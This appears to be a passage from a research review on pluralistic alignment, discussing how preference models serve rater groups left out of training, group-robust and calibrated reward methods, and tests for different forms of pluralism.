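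The guarantee doesn't extend to a group C that is unlike both. If the model gives one response a 90% chance on every pair and C always prefers the other, C's loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. This loss grows without limit as the model's confidence approaches 100%.

It also doesn't fully protect people within A or B. If older women are 10% of group B and everyone else in the group has zero loss, older women could have an average loss of 6.0 while B's average is only 0.60. A gap that large is unlikely, but limiting the average loss for older people and for women separately does not guarantee the same limit for older women.

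Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend the guarantee to some changes within groups. Their method prepares for slightly different prompts and for a share ρ of the labels on any pair being reversed. If all the training raters chose A, the best lead for A is then

ln((1 − ρ) / ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the lead is 2.94, so the model predicts a 95% chance of A instead of approaching certainty. With ρ = 0.2, it predicts 80%. This offers an absent group some protection, since a less confident model has a smaller loss when it is wrong. But on a distinctive pair, most of the absent group prefers B, so full protection would require ρ above 0.5. The best lead is then zero, so a model fully protected against a group with unknown preferences would not favor either response.

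Jian and Yang's full method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the worst group from 76.2% to 81.7% when the proportions of the groups changed. Reweighting the groups alone raised it to only 76.8%, while preparing for different prompts alone raised it to 80.4%. The groups were six clusters of similar texts and the preferences came from simulated scores, so the results are weak evidence about groups of people.

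Group-robust training could still help a group absent from the training data if that group's tastes resemble some mixture of the training groups' tastes. Researchers could test this directly with the data that Ramesh and colleagues used. They could train two models on four of the five countries, one to minimize the ordinary loss and the other to minimize the largest group loss, then compare the models on the fifth country and repeat this with each country held out.

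### Where to spend the next rating

For training, adding raters usually helps more than collecting extra ratings from the same people. The error bound in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* implies this, though only for raters drawn from the population the model will serve. It also seems better to spread ratings over many pairs than to collect several on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that one additional label on an item reduced log loss by 0.58 in a dataset of emotion labels, while a second reduced it by only 0.22. In all 15 cases simulated with a fixed budget, spreading labels across items did better than concentrating them. Emotion labels aren't preferences, however, and the paper warns against treating spreading as a universal rule.

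Test data, by contrast, needs several raters from a group on each pair to estimate the group's ceiling or find its distinctive pairs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that researchers often underestimate how many they need. On DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items.

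A developer has to recruit some members of a missing group to measure the accuracy gap, so it makes sense to recruit them as test raters first and check the result before paying for training data. If the group loses no more accuracy than random groups do, more of its ratings will probably add little. If it loses more, but other people's ratings of its prompts close the gap, collecting its prompts is enough. The case for recruiting the group in large numbers is strong only if those ratings don't close the gap.

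Developers can decide in stages how many raters to recruit from a group. Suppose accuracy on group D's test raters is 66% with no members of D in training, 69% with 40 and 70% with 160. The first 40 recruits account for three quarters of the improvement, so the money for the other 120 might be better spent on recruiting from another group that has no raters yet.

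## What a held-out-group result can show about pluralistic alignment

A preference model can predict most of a group's choices and still be wrong on every question where most of the group disagrees with the general majority. Suppose researchers leave group D out of the training data. On nine out of ten pairs of responses, 75% of D's members choose the response that the general majority prefers. On the tenth, 90% of them choose the response that the general majority rejects. The table compares a model that always predicts the general majority's choice with one that always predicts the choice of D's own majority.

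| Pairs | Share of the test | Accuracy on D, siding with the general majority | Accuracy on D, siding with D's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Distinctive | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 68.5% | 76.5% |

A model that gets every distinctive pair wrong loses only 8 points, and scattered errors could lower the score by the same amount. In a test with 1,000 pairs, a model that ranked all 100 distinctive pairs as D does but ranked 160 of the 900 ordinary pairs the wrong way round would also score 68.5%. The first model is probably worse for D because its errors always fall on the same subjects. If those subjects are religious, for example, a chatbot trained with that model will keep giving D's members the kind of religious answer they dislike.

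If the other raters outnumber D by enough, the held-out-group gap in this example could be zero. The missing 8 points would then show up only in the comparison with D's ceiling of 76.5%. In Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers, a similar disagreement did not show up in the model rankings. A dataset may contain hardly any distinctive pairs if its candidate responses are too alike.

### Why one score can't fit two opposed groups

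Now take a single pair of responses, X and Y. Among the raters, 80% belong to a group whose members choose X with probability 0.9, and 20% belong to a group whose members choose X with probability 0.1. A model that ignores who the rater is learns the average:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The model ranks X first, which is wrong for 90% of the smaller group. Its estimate of 74% is also 16 points too low for the larger group and 64 points too high for the smaller one.

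Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would only estimate the 0.74 more precisely. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the raters. They also prove a minimum distance between the pooled model and the model that would suit a given group. This minimum is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences or a smaller share of the raters.

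Changing the proportions changes which group the model fails.

| Share of raters who mostly prefer Y | Predicted chance of X | Accuracy on the group that prefers X | Accuracy on the group that prefers Y | Log loss on the group that prefers Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (left out) | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.08 |
| 20% | 74% | 90% | 10% | 1.24 |
| 40% | 58% | 90% | 10% | 0.84 |
| 60% | 42% | 10% | 90% | 0.58 |

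Between the first two rows, adding the group to the training data lowers its log loss but leaves the accuracy unchanged.

Real preference models may not even learn the average. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A widely used preference model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The annotators were guessing about other people, and the model is old, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the difference.

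### Which gaps developers can close

Opposed preferences cause a conflict only if both groups must receive the same response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type gets the full benefit from a different response and nothing from the other. A system that treats everyone alike delivers half of the possible benefit, however it chooses between them, while one that is given each user's type can deliver all of it.

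Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses people's group memberships and one comparison from each person to learn which responses to give. The groups can overlap, so a woman over 65 can belong to two groups, and the developer doesn't need to train a separate system for older women. The researchers measure the result by distortion, the benefit a group would get from its best fixed choice divided by the benefit it actually gets. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. A distortion of 1.28 means the best fixed choice would have given the group 28% more benefit. Coffee is a much simpler product than a chatbot, and the researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings.

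Knowing a user's group helps only if membership indicates what the user wants. When almost all of a group's members share a favorite response, the distortion can approach 1. When membership reveals nothing about preferences, the researchers prove that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a system that ignores groups. The guarantee also depends on how many of the group's members took part in training. Its margin of error grows without limit as that number approaches zero, so there is no useful guarantee for a group absent from training.

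Some responses have to be the same for everyone, such as the default answer to a user who has revealed nothing about themselves. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines the related choice of how to pick a mixture of language models that also does well with the least satisfied group. It uses votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and mostly groups them by the type or language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn groups favored different models 42% to 47% of the time, compared with about 50% for an even split. Raising the win rate for the worst-served group modestly lowered it for the best-served ones, and better data about either group would not remove that tradeoff.

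To find out which kind of gap they have, researchers can check what happens to everyone else when D joins the training data.

| Accuracy on D | Accuracy on other groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | The model lacked information about D |
| Rises | Falls | D and the others want different responses to similar prompts |
| Stays low, but a model trained only on D does better | Stays the same | The other raters outnumber D |
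| Stays low, and a model trained only on D does no better | Stays the same | D's members disagree with one another, or there is too little data |

Ordinary recruitment fully closes only the gap in the first row. The gaps in the second and third rows require a conditioned model or a decision about whose preference should prevail. If the training set stays the same size, adding D's ratings also means removing other people's, which could slightly lower accuracy on the other groups, so the random-group control is needed here too.

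### Which test suits which form of pluralism

Accuracy on a held-out group is not a direct measure of Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. Each needs its own version of the test.

| Form | What to leave out | What to measure on the missing group |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The group's ratings and its viewpoints | The share of its reasonable viewpoints that the system's answers include |
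| Steerable | The group's ratings and its label | Whether naming the group brings answers closer to its members' real ones |
| Distributional | The group's ratings | The distance between predicted and actual shares |

An accurate preference model can work against Overton pluralism. Suppose 60% of people rank an answer supporting car-free streets first, a balanced answer second, and an opposing answer third, and the other 40% rank the three in reverse. The supporting answer then beats the balanced one by 60 to 40, so a preference model that predicts every majority correctly will push a chatbot toward the supporting answer.

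Researchers have to examine a model's answers to measure Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people in the US to rate how well eight language models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They clustered the participants by opinion and calculated the share of clusters that felt represented. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. A held-out version would train a system without group D and then ask D's members the same thing. None of the 70 studies Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for testing this form of pluralism separately by country or subgroup. They recommend also measuring validity, the share of the system's viewpoints that people support, because a system could otherwise raise its coverage by inventing opinions. If people hold four views and a system presents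 five, two of which match, its coverage is 50% (two of four) and its validity is 40% (two of five).

The test should include prompts in which the user reveals an opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when given the user's beliefs.

To show steerable pluralism, a group label must bring the model's answers closer to the group's, not just change them. Suppose D's members split 70 to 30 on a question. Without a label, the model splits its answers 50 to 50, and when told to answer as a member of D, it splits them 95 to 5. The answers have moved in the right direction, but their distance from D's has grown from 20 points to 25. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring this change in distance, and including questions on which groups hardly differ, where the label should have almost no effect.

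A close match also doesn't show that steering helped. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which fitted small add-on modules to 13 groups, distinguishes how well a model matches a group from how much the fitting improved the match. If a group's opinions were already close to the original model's, the score can be high even if the fitting did nothing. The same amount of training produced different gains for different groups, though according to the paper this need not mean unfair treatment. Each module learned only its group's most common answer, so it represents the largest faction rather than the range of views within the group.

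Distributional pluralism is closest to what a preference model predicts, since the model already gives a probability for each choice. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the shares of D that chose each response, provided several members judged every pair. A single distance measure can still miss an important error. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The system misplaces only 10 percentage points, but it gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. A system can also come closer to each country's answers while flattening the differences between countries, as *PLURAL*'s models did.

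### Leaving out questions, groups and combinations

Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to hold out questions, groups and combinations of attributes, and to treat each as a test of a different ability. Cao and colleagues' survey predictions, for example, got worse for new questions but apparently not for new countries, a difference that one combined score would have hidden.

A model that predicts preferences well for older people and for women may still fail for older women. Suppose 70% of younger men, 50% of older men and 60% of younger women prefer response A. A conditioned model that has learned separate effects for age and gender will predict that 40% of older women prefer A. If 75% of them do, the model picks the wrong response, even though its training data included many older people and many women. To test for this, researchers would hold out only the older women. Such groups are often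 tiny, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting each group's size and checking whether the finer division reveals more than the coarse one.

They also suggest holding out later periods of data collection, because tastes and questions change. Another suggestion is to choose the average that fits the claim. An average over comparisons describes the typical choice, an average over groups weights each group equally, and the worst group's result can show a failure concentrated in one group. *MixDPO* (2026) shows why the choice of average can matter. It trained a small Llama model on PRISM and Community Alignment and measured how strongly the model favored the responses that people had chosen. The model tended to favor them less strongly for education groups with few raters, so the average over comparisons gave little weight to the groups with the worst results. All the groups were in the training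 data, so this result doesn't measure generalization to held-out groups. Some groups may also have been harder to predict.

### Are groups too crude?

Many researchers object to sorting people by demographics at all. Most variation lies within groups, as Wang and colleagues found for judgments of offensiveness. Raj likewise found that demographics did not explain why PRISM participants differed in how their ratings related to a model's scores.

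This is a strong objection to giving a preference model a person's demographic label and expecting it to predict what that person wants. It is weaker against a leave-one-group-out test of an ordinary preference model, which isn't given the label. The test requires only that developers might fail to recruit a certain kind of person, which they often do. Wu and Bodhwani similarly defend using demographic attributes to define and audit a population, but not treating them as evidence that its members share a viewpoint.

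However, group averages hide differences between individuals. If leaving D out lowers the model's score by 20 points for a tenth of D's members and doesn't change it for the rest, the average gap is 2 points. Researchers should therefore report how much the gap varies across people, after allowing for the noise in each person's result.

Another response is to model more of the variation within each group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models write several perspectives for each demographic group and combined them to predict a country's survey answers. The predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real answers than those of a method that gives each community a single distribution. But counting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population. If the weights and the predictions for every group had been accurate, population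 weighting should have worked better, so the good national match doesn't show that the method represented each group well.

### Pairwise calibration

Developers can also represent disagreement among raters without naming any groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single preference model with a small collection of weighted models. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer response A, seven out of ten equally weighted models should score A higher. Developers could then show users a range of answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

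The collection of models can be small. If researchers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error in the share of raters preferring a given response would be at most 1/(4k), however large the population. With 25 raters, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The researchers couldn't copy raters' preferences directly, so they trained models one at a time, fitting each to the disagreement the earlier ones had failed to reproduce. They tried this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four models matched the raters' shares better than any single model that always picks a winner.

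A model that always picks the majority's response is an easy standard to beat, because it treats a 70 to 30 split as 100 to 0, while an ordinary preference model can predict 70%. The collection's main advantage is that its models score responses differently, so each can be used to train a chatbot with a different point of view.

These points of view may not belong to anyone. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B and D to C, and the other half prefer B to A and C to D. A collection of two models, one preferring A and C and the other B and D, reproduces the 50–50 split on both pairs. Yet each model agrees with each rater on only one pair. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many populations can produce the same shares, so the method can't recover the groups behind them.

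A collection of models can match the preferences of its raters without matching those of its users. If 70% of raters prefer A, a collection that reproduces the 70% has no calibration error on those raters. But suppose a group that will make up a fifth of the users contributed no ratings, and only 10% of its members prefer A. The true share among users is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%, and the training data can't reveal the 12-point error. The researchers tested on held-out prompts but not on held-out people. With a dataset that includes rater identities, researchers could train the collection without one group's ratings and compare its predicted shares with that group's actual shares. They could also use ratings from some of that group's members to pick the best-fitting model and ratings from the others to check its fit.

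The method also needs several raters per pair. MultiPref has four, and if the true share of raters who prefer one response is 70%, the share among four raters will typically be off by 23 points. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes a similar problem in hate-speech data with three raters, where a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove models with extreme views without losing much calibration. They judge how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with the population, which could count against a peaceful minority. If 80% of people always prefer one response and 20% always prefer the other, a model of the majority disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, and a model of the minority disagrees 80% of the time. A rule that removes any model with more than three times the lowest possible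 disagreement would remove the minority's view entirely. The theorem allows this because it limits the average error over the whole population.

### Being predicted and having a say

Even if a model predicts a group's choices perfectly, the group has no control over what developers do with the predictions. Padmakumar and colleagues cite critics who would replace reliance on preferences with deliberation, in which people with different interests agree on standards. People who discuss a question can change their minds, propose a new answer or object to the question itself, none of which they can do by choosing between two responses.

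A rater's choice between two responses also doesn't show how strongly they prefer one. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 slightly prefer A, which gives each of them one unit more benefit than B, and 40 strongly prefer B, which gives each of them ten units more than A. A wins the vote, but it gives its supporters only 60 extra units in total, while B would give its supporters 400. A perfect model of the choices would miss this difference. Brodkey and colleagues show that the problem gets worse as people choose more consistently, because occasional reversals reveal a weak preference. If people choose an ideal response over a worthless one 88% of the time, the best possible guarantee is that the ideal system's benefit is at most 1.3 times the learned system's. At 98%, that limit rises to 2.1 times.

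Prediction can't replace participation, but some forms of participation depend on it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a personalized preference model for each potential member of a jury, followed by democratic filtering and jury adaptation. A model that predicts only 60% of a juror's choices correctly would misrepresent that person in four decisions out of ten, so a held-out test would be a sensible safeguard before such a jury stands in for people nobody asked. A good result would not be a reason to stop asking them. Suh and colleagues recommend their models, which predict the survey answers of groups with new labels, for pilot studies and for finding groups to oversample, not as replacements for human participants.

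### Preferences that developers shouldn't follow

Closing a gap is not always an improvement. If D's members tend to prefer medical answers that contain a false claim, a model trained with D will predict their choices better and reward the false claim more. Sorensen and colleagues note that developers may not want a steerable system to adopt every perspective, such as a hateful one. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the spread of opinion, although a neutral answer can have a hidden bias and too many refusals make a system less useful.

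The test is still useful in these cases because predicting a preference and acting on it are separate steps. Researchers can have qualified people mark the pairs in which one response is false or dangerous, then calculate the gap with and without those pairs. If D's gap is 4 points and 3 of them come from such pairs, only the remaining point is a reason to change the model in D's favor. The developer would also know how often it was overruling D and on which topics.

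The choice of which pairs to exclude isn't neutral either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of combining different preferences involves a choice of values. If the people who mark responses as unacceptable all come from the groups in the training data, they could remove exactly the pairs on which D has a legitimate disagreement. That would be less likely if they included members of D and finalized the list of excluded pairs before anyone saw the model's results.
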